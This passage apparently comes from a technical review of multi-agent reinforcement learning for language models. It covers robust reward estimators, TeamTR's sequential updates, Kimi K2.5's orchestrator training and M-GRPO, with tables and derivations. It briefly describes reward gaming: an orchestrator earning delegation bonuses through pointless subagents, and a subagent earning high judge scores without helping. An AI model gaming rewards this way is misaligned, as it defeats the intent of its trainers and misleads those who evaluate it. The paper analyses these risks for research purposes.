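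The planner did learn to use its partner's messages better. In one Sokoban example, the programming agent computed a path for the box. Before training, the planner followed that path itself and walked into a wall. After training, the planner first went behind the box and then pushed it along the path. The programming agent's message was correct in both cases.

### When the scores themselves are unreliable

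Comparing the right texts doesn't help if the scores are wrong. A program can check a numerical answer reliably, but a language model that grades answers sometimes gives absurd scores. In *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li and colleagues train pairs of agents that criticise each other's answers, and try to limit the effect of such scores on the training.

Suppose three of eight attempts deserve 0 and five deserve 1, but the grader gives one of the good ones 20. The mean becomes 3, so the four other correct answers get negative advantages. The robust estimator avoids this by splitting the scores into blocks, estimating a centre for each block, and taking the median of these estimates. Within each block, it gives less weight to scores far from the centre, and it uses the data to set how much less.

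This fixes only half of the problem, because the method keeps the ordinary standard deviation, which is 6.4 in the example instead of 0.48. If the robust centre is 0.6, a correct answer gets +0.06 and a wrong one gets −0.09, so the signs are right but the training signal is very weak. The answer with the absurd score still gets +3.0.

Li and colleagues trained the pairs with artificial noise that often contained extreme values. On MATH500, the robust version beat plain GRPO by between 0 and 1.6 points. The largest gain was ten points on AMC23, or four of 40 problems. For one 7B team, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 16.7% to 10%, a difference of two problems.

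The estimator is also inaccurate when scores are lopsided. In the paper's own simulation, which used a long-tailed distribution with a true mean of 1, its average error with 200 samples was 2.44, compared with 0.44 for the ordinary mean. With 5,000 samples, the ordinary mean's error fell to 0.11, while the robust estimator's didn't improve. A problem that the team rarely solves also produces lopsided scores, and the unusual score may be a real success. The method therefore suits an unreliable grader better than pass-or-fail tests.

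### Do more specialised agents make it worse?

Feng and colleagues claim that as a team gains specialised roles, a single baseline becomes more likely to fit some agent badly. They argue this from the formula, and their experiments don't test it. The mathematics team had two agents and the search team had three, but the teams also differed in task and model. Excluding the failed run, the correction improved the three-agent team's result by 1.8 points and the two-agent team's by 3.2.

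The number of agents doesn't appear in the factor. If eight specialists each act once in every attempt, all eight factors are 1. More roles can cause trouble if the team calls some of them, such as a debugger or a second reviewer, only when things go wrong, because each such role is another chance for a poor fit. Even then, the group size limits how large any one factor can get, regardless of team size.

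Zhao and colleagues also tried teams of up to seven agents, in which several reasoners and programmers worked on AIME 2024 problems and passed their results to a judge. With seven agents, plain GRPO levelled off at 34.1%, while AT-GRPO reached 47.7%, which suggests that better comparisons matter in a larger team. But the ordinary pair trained with AT-GRPO scored 50% with shared weights and 57% with separate ones, so these results don't show that the larger team was worth having. It is also unclear from the description whether the researchers trained a new team at each size or added agents to a trained one.

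In *When Does Multi-Agent RL Improve LLM Workflows?*, Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the normalisation from Dr. MAS in three kinds of team. The two-agent team had a generator that wrote an answer and an evaluator that could send it back. The four-agent team had three voters and an aggregator. The five-agent team had an orchestrator that wrote a plan, three workers and a synthesiser that wrote the final answer. The table shows accuracy in mathematics for a model with 1.7 billion weights when each role had its own copy of the weights.

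| Team | Agents | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator and evaluator | 2 | 28.7 | 57.6 |
| Voters and aggregator | 4 | 31.2 | 50.9 |
| Orchestrator, workers and synthesiser | 5 | 32.1 | 55.5 |

A trained single agent scored 49.9%. When Zeng and colleagues used that agent's policy in every role, the resulting team matched or beat the trained four- and five-agent teams. Only the two-agent team with separate weights did better, at every model size in mathematics and at the two smaller sizes in coding. The researchers trained each team once and treat differences below about two points as ties.

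In the four- and five-agent teams, every agent acts once per attempt, so the factor is 1 and the correction changes nothing. Accuracy could still decline after its peak because the voters' weights were updated more often than the aggregator's. The three voters shared one set of weights and together produced three times as many texts as the aggregator. The training software made one update for each fixed-size batch of texts, so the voters' weights changed three times per training step while the aggregator's changed once. Merging the voters' three updates into one delayed the decline.

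When all roles shared one set of weights, the imbalance came from how the software averaged the training signal. It averaged over the words of each text, so a short verdict could count as much as a long solution. The deciding agent therefore had too much influence on the weights, and the solvers learned slowly. Counting the solvers' texts more heavily made learning as fast as with separate weights, but accuracy still declined after its peak in the same way.

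## Updating two to eight agents one after another: a direct test of team size

The teams of two, four and five agents that Zeng and colleagues trained differed in design as well as size, so they can't show what size alone does to training. In *TeamTR*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of size by using one procedure to train teams of two, three, four, five, six and eight copies of the same small model. They also give a theory of why larger teams might fail when agents with separate weights learn one after another from attempts recorded before any of them changed.

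### Learning from an outdated team

Suppose a planner, a solver and a checker take turns writing into a shared context. At the start of a training round, the team attempts a batch of problems and the trainer saves the attempts. The trainer then uses them to update the planner, then the solver, then the checker. Reusing the attempts saves computation, because generating text takes more computation than any other part of the training.

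But the planner writes different plans after its update. The solver still learns from replies to the old plans, and the checker learns from conversations between the old versions of both its partners. An update that seems to help when judged on the recordings may therefore make the real team worse.

A limit on the size of each update keeps this drift in check. The trainer measures the size by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between an agent's old and new policies,

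$$D = \mathbb{E}_{m\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(m\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{new}}(m\mid s)}\right],$$

where $m$ is a message and $s$ is the context it responds to. The average of $D$ over contexts may not exceed a limit $\delta$. The policies within the limit form a trust region, so called because data from the old policy is still a fair guide to how they will behave. Xie and colleagues set $\delta$ to 0.01. For an agent that chose between two messages with equal probability, this would allow a shift to about 57% and 43%. The divergence of a message is the sum over its tokens, so in a long message the average token's probability can barely move.

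### Why the penalty grows faster than the team

Xie and colleagues prove a lower limit on how much a team improves in one round. The limit equals the gains estimated from the recordings, minus both a penalty for drift and an allowance for errors in the estimates.

1. An update within the limit changes the probability of any set of messages by at most $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ on average, or about 7 percentage points for $\delta = 0.01$.
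2. The new messages enter the shared context and affect every later turn. The mix of contexts that the team meets therefore shifts too, by an amount that is at most proportional to $\sqrt{\delta}$.
3. With fresh recordings, the estimated gain from an update overlooks only the shift that this update causes. The resulting error is at most $c\sqrt{\delta}$, where $c$ depends on the discount and the size of the advantages.
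4. With old recordings, the estimate for the second agent also overlooks the shift that the first agent caused, so the error can reach $2c\sqrt{\delta}$. For the third agent it can reach $3c\sqrt{\delta}$, and so on.
5. Over a round of $n$ updates, the penalty is $nc\sqrt{\delta}$ with fresh recordings. With old ones it is

$$(1 + 2 + \dots + n)\,c\sqrt{\delta} = \frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,c\sqrt{\delta}.$$

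In units of $c\sqrt{\delta}$, the penalty for three agents is 6 with old recordings and 3 with fresh ones. For eight agents, it is 36 with old recordings and 8 with fresh ones. A trainer could also keep the old recordings and make smaller updates, but for eight agents, $\delta$ would have to be about twenty times smaller to bring the penalty down to the fresh-recording level, and this would slow down learning.

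The penalty is a worst case, and the bound is too loose to predict how much accuracy a team will lose. The constant is $c = \sqrt{2}\,\gamma A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest possible advantage. By the same kind of inequality, the true value of the estimated gain from any update within the limit is at most $\sqrt{2\delta}\,A_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The penalty for a single fresh update is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that maximum, so with a discount of 0.5 or more, the guaranteed improvement is never above zero, even for one agent. The useful part of the theory is its account of how errors accumulate, which needs to be tested by experiment.

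### Fresh attempts before every update

TeamTR discards the recordings after each update. The trainer computes advantages from the current team's attempts as in GRPO, except that it caps extreme values. It then updates one agent while the others stay fixed. A penalty discourages the agent from moving away from its old policy, and the trainer adjusts the penalty or stops early to keep the measured divergence within $\delta$. The partly updated team then makes new attempts for the next agent's update, and the round ends when every agent has been updated once.

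The method relies on the agents taking turns. If only one agent writes at a time, the team's divergence in any context equals the divergence of the agent whose turn it is. The trainer can then estimate the team's divergence from the probabilities of that agent's tokens, without considering every combination of messages the team might produce.

To compare team sizes, the researchers started all agents as Qwen3-1.7B, trained them for 30 rounds, and repeated each run three times. They tested the teams on MATH-500. To measure drift, they estimated the gain from each update twice, once from the recordings made at the start of the round and once from fresh ones, and added up the differences over the final round.

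| Agents | Drift, old recordings | Drift, fresh recordings | Accuracy, old recordings | Accuracy, fresh recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 82.1 | 83.5 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.07 | 75.8 | 86.1 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.09 | 71.2 | 86.8 |
| 6 | 1.02 | 0.11 | 66.3 | 87.2 |
| 8 | 1.89 | 0.15 | 58.7 | 87.9 |

A team of eight ended up 23 points less accurate than a pair when trained on old recordings, but 4 points more accurate when trained on fresh ones. Reusing recordings therefore caused the damage, which grew with every agent added. Adding agents did not by itself make these teams harder to train. The agents' agreement on correct answers followed the same pattern, falling from 76% to 42% with old recordings and rising from 79% to 85% with fresh ones.

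### How well the drift fits the theory

Xie and colleagues report that drift grew in proportion to $n^{1.94}$ with old recordings and $n^{1.07}$ with fresh ones, close to the theory's exponents of 2 and 1. The averages in the table rise somewhat faster, about 24-fold and fivefold between two and eight agents, which corresponds to exponents of about 2.3 and 1.2.

The steeper growth with old recordings still fits the theory, because this measure of drift leaves out the shift that each agent's own update causes. The relevant sum is therefore $0 + 1 + \dots + (n-1) = n(n-1)/2$, which grows 28-fold between two and eight agents. Multiplying it by 0.068 gives every measured value to within 0.02.

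The almost straight line for fresh recordings is harder to explain. A team trained with TeamTR also moves away from where it began the round, and the bound allows this distance to grow just as quickly. TeamTR avoids learning from the outdated recordings, but that alone doesn't explain why they still match the current team so well. Perhaps agents that learn from fresh recordings make changes that disturb one another less. A second measure, comparing the contexts themselves, gave similar exponents of 1.91 and 1.05.

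When agents in teams of three learned from old recordings, the mismatch was consistently larger for the third agent to be updated than for the second. This supports the idea that the errors accumulate within a round.

### What the comparison of sizes leaves open

The researchers kept the total number of attempts per round the same for both methods by giving each update a smaller batch, so TeamTR's advantage can't come from more data. But the sweep doesn't show how many attempts a team of eight needs before each agent gets a clear signal from the shared reward, because the researchers didn't vary the number of attempts per round at a given team size.

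The sweep also doesn't show that eight agents are worth having. With fresh recordings, accuracy rose by 1.7 points from two agents to three, but only by 0.7 from six to eight, which is less than the variation between runs. The sweep didn't compare the teams with a single agent given the same token budget, or with best-of-N. In the main experiments, three 8B agents reached 88.1% on AIME 2024 and a single agent trained with GRPO reached 39.1%, but the single agent had only one team member's share of the training budget.

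### Which parts of the method mattered

Xie and colleagues removed or changed parts of TeamTR in a team of three Qwen3-8B agents and tested the results on AIME 2024.

| Attempts used for each update | Limit on update size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh every time | 0.01 | 88.1 |
| Fresh every time | 0.001 | 82.5 |
| Fresh every time | 0.1 | 75.1 |
| Fresh every time | None | 68.3 |
| Fresh after every second update | 0.01 | 79.3 |
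| Old, reweighted | 0.01 | 74.5 |
| Old | 0.01 | 71.1 |

Training on fresh attempts without a limit gave slightly lower accuracy than training on old attempts with one, so the limit matters at least as much as whether the attempts are fresh. Too tight a limit also lowered accuracy, presumably because the agents had learned less by the end of training. The order of the updates hardly mattered, with accuracy between 86.9% and 87.5% for a fixed, reversed or random order.

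How much old recordings lowered the score also depended on the task. The three 8B agents lost 17 points on AIME 2024 but only about 4 on MATH-500. Larger models were affected too. A team of models with 8, 14 and 32 billion weights scored 77.8% on AIME 2024 with old recordings and 92.5% with fresh ones.

Reweighting is the standard way to correct outdated data. It gives a recorded attempt more weight if the updated agents are more likely to produce it than the old ones were. This weight is a product of probability ratios, one for each message from an updated agent, so a few attempts soon dominate. In a team of five, 100 recorded attempts were worth only about four independent ones by the last agent's turn. The exact figures are doubtful because 15.2% of the weights were above 10. Correct weights average 1, so at most 10% should exceed 10. Still, the low accuracy after reweighting suggests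 that reweighting is a poor substitute for new attempts.

Training on new attempts took little extra computation. Over 40 rounds with three agents, TeamTR generated 158.3 million tokens, 11.1% more than the 142.5 million generated when training on old recordings. Each update took 12% longer. The increase is small because both methods recorded nearly the same number of attempts in total and differed mainly in when they recorded them. If every update needed its own full-sized batch, the computation would grow with the number of agents.

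Replacing a teammate causes the same kind of shift as updating one. When the researchers swapped a 1.5B agent for an 8B agent from a newer model family, accuracy on AIME 2024 immediately dropped by 18 points. The drop was 3 points when they first unified the prompts and message formats and trained the new agent to imitate the old one on 500 typical contexts.

### Where the result applies

The theorem covers teams in which one agent writes at a time, but not teams whose agents work in parallel or make overlapping tool calls. TeamTR raised a tool-using team's average success on the customer-service benchmark τ-bench from 45.6% to 52.9%, but those agents also took turns.

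The quadratic penalty also requires the trainer to update agents one after another within a round. If all agents share weights and the trainer updates those weights once per round, no agent learns from recordings that a teammate's earlier update has made obsolete. Larger teams with shared weights may still have trouble with credit assignment, or with the gradient spikes that Feng and colleagues link to differences between roles, but this result is no reason to expect their errors to grow with $n^2$.

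### A noisier reward with nine agents

Teams can also become harder to train when their agents never read one another's work. In *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs*, Ben-Gal and Tong (2026) studied teams in which each agent solves a problem from GSM8K alone and a router picks one answer. The trainer scores only that answer, and the score is the team's shared reward. Each agent used a frozen Llama-3.2-3B model with its own adapter, a small set of added trainable weights.

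Suppose the router picks at random from $N$ equally accurate, independent agents. Each agent's answer then decides the score in one attempt out of $N$, so the correlation between its own correctness and the team's score is $1/N$. This is weaker than the $1/\sqrt{N}$ correlation when the score is the sum of the agents' contributions. The number of attempts needed for an equally clear signal grows with $N^2$, so nine agents need nine times as many attempts as three.

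Ben-Gal and Tong compared the shared reward with a contribution signal, which subtracts from that reward an estimate of what the team would have scored without the agent. The estimate rates unscored answers by how many other answers agree with them. Both signals push an agent in the same direction on average and differ only in noise. For one of the two roles measured, the contribution signal was 41% as noisy as the shared reward with three agents, 15% with six and 9% with nine. The figures for the other role were almost the same.

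They then trained teams of nine, in which three agents stayed fixed and six learned. The six were three copies of each of two roles. Each copy of a role learned from a different signal, so the signals could be compared within the same team. At the highest of the three learning rates in the main test, four of the ten copies with the shared reward collapsed, ending more than five points below their untrained accuracy, while none of the copies with the contribution signal did. Across all three rates, the contribution signal did better in 24 of 30 comparisons.

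With teams of three, the two signals gave similar results, but those teams also used a learned router, trained all their agents and had half the learning rate that caused the collapses. Because of these differences, the collapses are not good evidence about team size, though the measurements of noise are. A simpler rule that rewarded only the agent whose answer the router picked also did fairly well. The contribution signal beat it in 21 of 30 comparisons, too few to rule out chance.

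### Studies that varied something else

Some other experiments vary team size but do not test how it affects the kind of training discussed here. *Agent Q-Mix* (2026) varied the number of agents from one to ten, and accuracy on the Beyond-AIME mathematics benchmark rose from 18% with one agent to 38% with four and 41% with ten. The training taught the agents whom to communicate with and appears to have left the language model's weights unchanged. In *LangMARL* (2026), agents learn from feedback in words. Teams of 10 or 20 agents playing a game called Pistonball improved with more attempts at first, then levelled off.

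In *MAPoRL*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of agents to debate for three turns, then tested them in groups of three. Agents trained on a language-inference task improved from 67.7% to 72.0% on GSM8K over the three turns, while untrained agents fell from 67.7% to 64.0%. The skill evidently carried over to a new task and a larger group. But the researchers didn't train agents in groups of three for comparison, and each agent had its own reward.

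The number of separately trained policies can matter more than the number of agents. In *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, Mao and Perrault (2026) used a version of MAGRPO to train agents for games with two or seven players. Each agent chose from a list of feasible actions, such as cleaning up the nearest dirt, and a program computed the individual moves. They compared one shared adapter with a separate adapter for each agent, with one training run for each version.

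| Game | Agents | Shared adapter | Separate adapters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanup (apples eaten) | 7 | 0.10 | 93.25 |
| Commons Harvest (apples eaten) | 7 | 90.44 | 95.68 |
| Overcooked (soups delivered) | 2 | 2.25 | 6.80 |

In Cleanup, apples grow only if someone keeps the river clean. With separate adapters, three agents learned to clean, three learned to eat and one barely moved. With a shared adapter, all seven behaved alike and almost no apples grew. Commons Harvest also has seven players but doesn't require different roles, and there the shared adapter did nearly as well as separate ones. The collapse in Cleanup was therefore probably due more to the need for specialisation than to team size.

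High scores didn't always mean the agents were cooperating. In the Overcooked kitchen in the table, each cook could make soup alone, and one trained agent did most of the work while the other chose to wait 72% of the time. Mao and Perrault also trained a pair in a kitchen where the cooks had to pass ingredients across a counter. That pair delivered an average of 7.57 soups, and neither agent could deliver any without the other.

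## Training the coordinator alone or together with its helpers: Kimi K2.5 and M-GRPO

TeamTR trains agents in turn, freezing the others while each one learns. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trains only one member of the team, the orchestrator, in its model Kimi K2.5. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how this agent learns to split up a task and hand the parts to subagents, whose weights stay frozen throughout training. In *Multi-Agent Deep Research*, Hong, Yin and colleagues (2025) instead train a main agent together with its subagents, using a method called M-GRPO, and compare the result with freezing the subagents.

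### One learner and many frozen subagents

Kimi K2.5's orchestrator has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and instructions, and another that gives a subagent a task. The orchestrator can start many subagents at once, and each sends back a single message when it finishes. In one example, the researchers gave K2.5 24 hours of video-game recordings in 32 files and asked for a web page with a timeline of events. The orchestrator started 32 subagents, one for each file, and later nine more to extract short clips.

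The Kimi researchers freeze the subagents to avoid ambiguous credit and unstable training. Whether the final answer is right or wrong doesn't show which subagents did their jobs well. When the subagents are frozen, the optimiser treats their reports like web search results and changes only the probability of the orchestrator's own text. The orchestrator also doesn't have to keep adapting to subagents that are learning at the same time.

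Freezing the subagents doesn't make the reward less noisy, though. A sensible division of the task still gets a negative advantage if a subagent happens to fail. All the orchestrator's decisions in one attempt also share the same advantage, so it still needs many attempts to learn which decisions helped.

The frozen subagents are copies of the model saved partway through its earlier training, so they can already search and use tools. To save computation, the researchers first train the orchestrator with small subagents and then switch to larger ones. Abrupt changes of teammates like this lowered accuracy in the TeamTR experiments, but Kimi's orchestrator keeps training afterward and can adjust.

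### Bonuses for delegating

The researchers call their method parallel-agent reinforcement learning (PARL). The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r_{\text{PARL}} = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

Here $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result, $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents, and $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards it when the subagents complete their subtasks. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ shrink to zero during training, so by the end the reward depends only on the final result.

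The bonus for starting subagents is meant to prevent what the researchers call serial collapse, in which the orchestrator stops delegating and does everything itself. Suppose that early in training the orchestrator solves 50% of problems alone but only 30% when it delegates, because it still writes poor instructions. If it delegates in half of its attempts, the average reward is 0.4. Delegated attempts then have an average advantage of −0.1 and solo attempts +0.1, so the orchestrator learns to stop delegating before it can improve at it. A bonus of 0.3 for delegating would raise the average advantage of delegated attempts to +0.05 and lower that of solo attempts to −0.05. Once delegating works better than working alone, the bonus is no longer needed.

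The orchestrator can earn the bonus by starting many subagents with pointless tasks, which the researchers call spurious parallelism. Rewarding completed subtasks discourages it from assigning tasks that subagents can't finish, but may not stop it from assigning trivial ones, which they can finish easily. The fading weights help because starting pointless subagents eventually adds nothing to the reward.

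### Counting only the slowest subagent

A limit on steps also pushes the orchestrator towards useful delegation. A step is roughly one tool call or other action. The researchers don't count every step, but only those that determine how long the user has to wait:

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\Big).$$

An attempt has $T$ stages. In each stage, the formula adds the orchestrator's own steps, usually one, to those of the slowest subagent.

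Suppose the task is to look up 40 companies and each takes ten steps. One agent working alone needs 400 steps. If the orchestrator gives ten companies to each of four subagents, that stage takes $1 + 100 = 101$ critical steps. With 40 subagents it takes $1 + 10 = 11$. But if one company needs 60 steps, the stage takes 61, and adding subagents for the other companies doesn't help. The orchestrator therefore does best when it divides the work evenly.

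This measure limits waiting time but not total work. Fifty more subagents that each spend five steps on something useless would add 250 steps to the total but leave the number of critical steps at 11. Jha and colleagues, by contrast, reduce a winning team's reward according to the tokens it used, which would penalise those fifty subagents.

The researchers also chose training tasks that favour delegation. Some require searching many independent sources, and others involve several lines of reasoning that are combined late, reading long documents, or downloading many files. A single agent would have trouble finishing them within the step limits. The prompts contain no instruction to work in parallel. During training, the orchestrator's accuracy and the number of subagents it ran in parallel both rose gradually.

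### Better scores and shorter waits

The table compares K2.5 as a single agent and as an orchestrator with subagents. BrowseComp tests finding facts that are hard to locate on the web. WideSearch tests collecting large sets of facts, and its score reflects both how many of the reported items are right and how many of the right items the answer includes. The third benchmark, Moonshot AI's own, covers large searches, bulk downloads, reading over 100 documents and writing very long texts.

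| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| In-house benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 |

Most of the 17.8-point gain on BrowseComp probably has little to do with coordination. The single agent failed automatically if its context filled up before it had an answer. When the researchers let it discard its history and continue instead, it scored 74.9, 3.5 points below the team. A subagent's search results stay in its own context and only its report reaches the orchestrator, so delegation is partly a way to keep the orchestrator's context from filling up. *Kimi K2.5* describes this as a form of context management.

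The team could also do much more work than the single agent. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps, and each subagent it started could take up to 100. None of these comparisons matches the total number of tokens between the single agent and the team, and none includes best-of-N.

The gain in speed is easier to attribute to parallel work. On WideSearch, the researchers measured how long each setup took to reach a target score. As the target rose from 30% to 70%, the single agent's time grew from 1.8 to over 7 units, while the team's stayed between 0.6 and 1.6, so the team was 3 to 4.5 times as fast. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K2.5*, reports an 80% cut in running time in internal tests, which would make the team five times as fast.

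These results don't show how much the training contributed, because the table has no row for an orchestrator with the same tools but no PARL training. It also has no row for a team whose subagents were also trained, so the Kimi researchers argue for freezing the subagents without a published comparison to support it.

### Later Kimi models

K2.5 could start up to 100 subagents on one task and make up to 1,500 tool calls. Moonshot AI's help page *Agent Swarm* says that K2.6 raised these limits to 300 subagents and over 4,000 tool calls in April 2026, and that the feature now runs on Kimi K3. The page still describes the same training method, in which only the orchestrator learns, and compares it to training a coach while leaving the players as they are.

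The same page also reports much lower BrowseComp scores, with accuracy rising from 15.9% with a single agent to 33.3% with subagents, and the number of critical steps falling by about 40%. These figures may come from an earlier model or a different setup, since K2.5 alone scored 60.6%. A 40% reduction would make the team only about 1.7 times as fast, so the saving on WideSearch may not carry over to tasks that are harder to divide.

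Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), doesn't discuss how subagents are trained. It reports that K3 scored 90.4 on BrowseComp with a one-million-token context and no method for clearing it, and it doesn't mention subagents in connection with this result. The K2.5 team scored 78.4, and K2.5's context held 256,000 tokens. The larger context can't explain the whole improvement, because K3 is also stronger in many other ways. Still, a single agent that rarely fills its context has less to gain from subagents that keep their search results out of it.

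### How M-GRPO trains the subagents too

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Ant Group, trained a team of agents to do research on the web. A main agent plans, decides what to delegate and writes the final answer. It can call a subagent, which searches the web, reads pages and reports back. Both start from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, but each has its own copy of the weights, which training updates separately. The main agent may call the subagent several times in one attempt, and every call uses the same subagent policy.

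Training the two together makes the amount of subagent training data vary from one update to the next, because each attempt produces one record of the main agent's work but anywhere from a few to many records of subagent calls. One training step deals with this problem as follows.

1. The team attempts each question eight times.
2. The main agent earns up to 0.9 for a correct answer and 0.1 for the right format. An answer in the wrong format earns nothing, even if it is correct.
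3. The trainer compares the main agent's eight rewards with one another, as in ordinary GRPO, and uses the resulting advantages only for the main agent.
4. Each subagent call earns its own reward. This consists of 0.1 for format, up to 0.4 for the correctness of the main agent's final answer, and up to 0.5 for the quality of the subagent's work, as judged by another language model. A report in the wrong format again earns nothing.
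5. The trainer adjusts every attempt to exactly eight subagent calls. If there were fewer, it copies some at random, and if there were more, it drops some at random. Hong and colleagues recommend a number that about 99% of attempts don't exceed, so that the trainer rarely has to drop any.
6. The trainer compares the 64 subagent rewards with one another and computes a separate advantage for each call.
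7. Two groups of computers update the two models separately. They only need to exchange rewards and similar small records through a shared database.

The subagent's reward is therefore only partly shared, which reduces the ambiguity that led the Kimi researchers to freeze their subagents. If the judge's score runs from 0 to 1, a subagent that finds the right page in an attempt that later fails earns $0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6$. That is slightly more than the $0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5$ that a subagent earns for finding nothing useful in an attempt that succeeds anyway.

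Hong and colleagues call the balance between the two weights, 0.4 and 0.5, crucial. They argue that too much weight on the final answer makes the signal noisy, while too much on the judge's score lets the subagent learn to earn high scores from the judge without helping the main agent. They don't report an experiment with other weights. The judge may also be a weak point, since training collapsed in the planner–reasoner experiments when a reward model scored every turn.

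### What copying the calls changes

M-GRPO measures the subagent's rewards against their own mean and standard deviation. Dr. MAS later used the same idea to prevent oversized updates. The two methods differ in how much weight they give to attempts with many calls. In Dr. MAS, each text counts once, so an attempt with eight subagent calls has four times the influence of an attempt with two. In M-GRPO, both attempts supply eight records, so they have equal influence, and each call in the two-call attempt counts about four times as much as each call in the eight-call attempt.

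This keeps long, failing searches from dominating the subagent's training, but the random copying adds some noise. Six copies divided at random between two calls usually split unevenly, so one call may count five or six times and the other only two or three. Giving each call a fixed weight of four would have the same average effect without this randomness.

Hong and colleagues found that the team earned higher training rewards with this alignment than without it. But the version without it was an earlier implementation that also learned from outdated attempts, so the comparison doesn't show whether the copying itself helped. Xie and colleagues showed how much outdated attempts can harm a team whose agents learn one after another.

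### Easy questions first

M-GRPO trains the team in two stages. The first stage uses simple artificial questions, mainly to teach the required formats. The reward rose steadily from zero, then levelled off at a high value.

In the second stage, the team works on harder questions that require it to connect more facts. The researchers also selected questions that the team had rarely solved before training. If all eight attempts at such a question fail, the main agent learns nothing from it, but the subagent still can, since the judge may give its calls different scores.

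### Joint training against a frozen subagent

For the second stage, Hong and colleagues compared three setups. In the first, both agents learned. In the second, the main agent learned while the subagent stayed frozen, much as in Kimi's method. In the third, a single agent trained with GRPO did the planning and had all the subagent's tools.

On the training questions, the team earned the most reward when both agents learned and less when only the main agent did. The single agent earned the least. The researchers tested the models every 25 training steps on three benchmarks. GAIA contains practical tasks for an assistant, XBench-DeepSearch tests research across many sources, and WebWalkerQA tests website navigation. Training both agents beat training only the main agent on all three benchmarks throughout the second stage. Hong and colleagues publish these results as curves without a table of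 scores, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the lead.

The single agent's last place is weak evidence that teams are better, because it trained on 32 graphics processors while the team used 64, and it had to fit the plan and all the search results into one context. The comparison between the two versions of the team is fairer, since both started from the same first-stage checkpoint and had the same structure. Averaging over three test runs makes each checkpoint's score more reliable, but it doesn't show how much the result would vary if the researchers repeated the training.

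Joint training may have done better for either of two reasons. The agents may have learned to work together, with the subagent reporting what the main agent needed. Or the subagent may have become better at searching, which would help any main agent. The second explanation is quite plausible because half of the subagent's reward came from the judge's score for its own work. Training a subagent alone on the judge's score and then freezing it would help separate the two explanations.

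Hong and colleagues show that freezing a moderately skilled subagent lowers performance, but this doesn't establish that Moonshot AI would do better by training a hundred subagents together. Before the second stage, M-GRPO's frozen subagent had been trained only on simple questions. Kimi's subagents come from a much larger model that had already learned to use tools, so they may have less to gain from further training. Kimi's orchestrator can also start many more subagents, which makes it harder to work out how much each one contributed to the result.

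Freezing the subagents also has a drawback that better subagents don't remove, because only the orchestrator can adapt. If subagents tend to leave out the source of a fact, the orchestrator can learn to request it in every task description, but the subagents can't learn to include it unprompted.

### Hundreds of subagents, one learner

Kimi can use up to 300 subagents when deployed, far more than the pairs and small groups in most other studies, but PARL trains only one policy. Extra subagents increase the computation needed for each attempt without adding weights to update. M-GRPO trains two policies, however many times the main agent calls its subagent.

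*Kimi K2.5* also mentions up to 100,000 agent tasks running at once during reinforcement learning. This is the capacity of the whole training system, which runs many separate attempts in parallel, not the size of one team. It would be enough for 1,000 teams of 100 agents.

The largest teams also do work that requires little coordination between subagents. In one of Moonshot AI's examples, 300 subagents searched for the leading creators in 100 YouTube categories. In another, 20 subagents each rewrote a novel in a different literary style. The subagents could do this without reading one another's work, so the 300-subagent example is weak evidence about whether 300 agents could learn to solve a problem they have to discuss.

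Other companies also run many agents in parallel, but they have published less about how the agents learn to coordinate. Zhang reviewed the public material on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code up to May 2026. Codex manages parallel programming agents, and Anthropic has described how sixteen copies of Claude built a C compiler together. Neither company had disclosed whether it used reinforcement learning to train this coordination. Zhang considers Kimi the clearest public example of a trained orchestrator. Kimi's PARL includes a reward for starting subagents, but none of the 84 works in Zhang's collection had an explicit method for training a team to decide when to stop.

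## Identical agents without roles: s³, trained in fours and tested up to sixteen

In s³, which Jha and colleagues introduced in November 2026, a team consists of copies of one small model with shared weights. The team has no leader, roles or turn order, whereas Kimi has an orchestrator that assigns work to subagents. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and can't see its teammates' reasoning or tool results, so agents can share information only through messages.

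Agents have two optional messaging tools, one that sends a message to a single teammate or to everyone and one that opens unread messages. When a message arrives, the software tells the recipient who it is from, but the agent has to open the message to read it. An agent that stops calling tools goes idle, uses no tokens, and resumes when the next message arrives. For every attempt, the software draws new agent names from a pool of 64 and lists each agent's teammates in random order, which prevents agents from learning conventions such as "agent_1 always collects the answers".

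All the agents generate text at the same time on one server, so an agent that wrote a lot could finish most of its work before its teammates had contributed anything. The software therefore splits generation into pieces of at most 1,024 tokens and delivers notifications between them.

### A reward for the team's best answer

The team's reward is

$$R = S\,(1 - 0.25\,u),$$

where $S$ is 1 if at least one agent reaches the correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and $u$ is the share of the team's token allowance that it used. A winning team that uses half its allowance earns 0.875. The least a winning team can earn is 0.75, and a losing team earns 0 however many tokens it used. If losing teams also paid for their tokens, a team that was struggling would do better to give up early.

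The reward depends on the team's best outcome because a sum over agents would favour larger teams even when they achieved nothing more. Eight agents that all submitted the same correct answer would earn twice as much as four. An average would rise with the number of agents that had the right answer, so each agent would tend to solve the problem alone and then try to persuade the others. When the reward depends on the best outcome, extra agents raise it only if they help the team win or save tokens.

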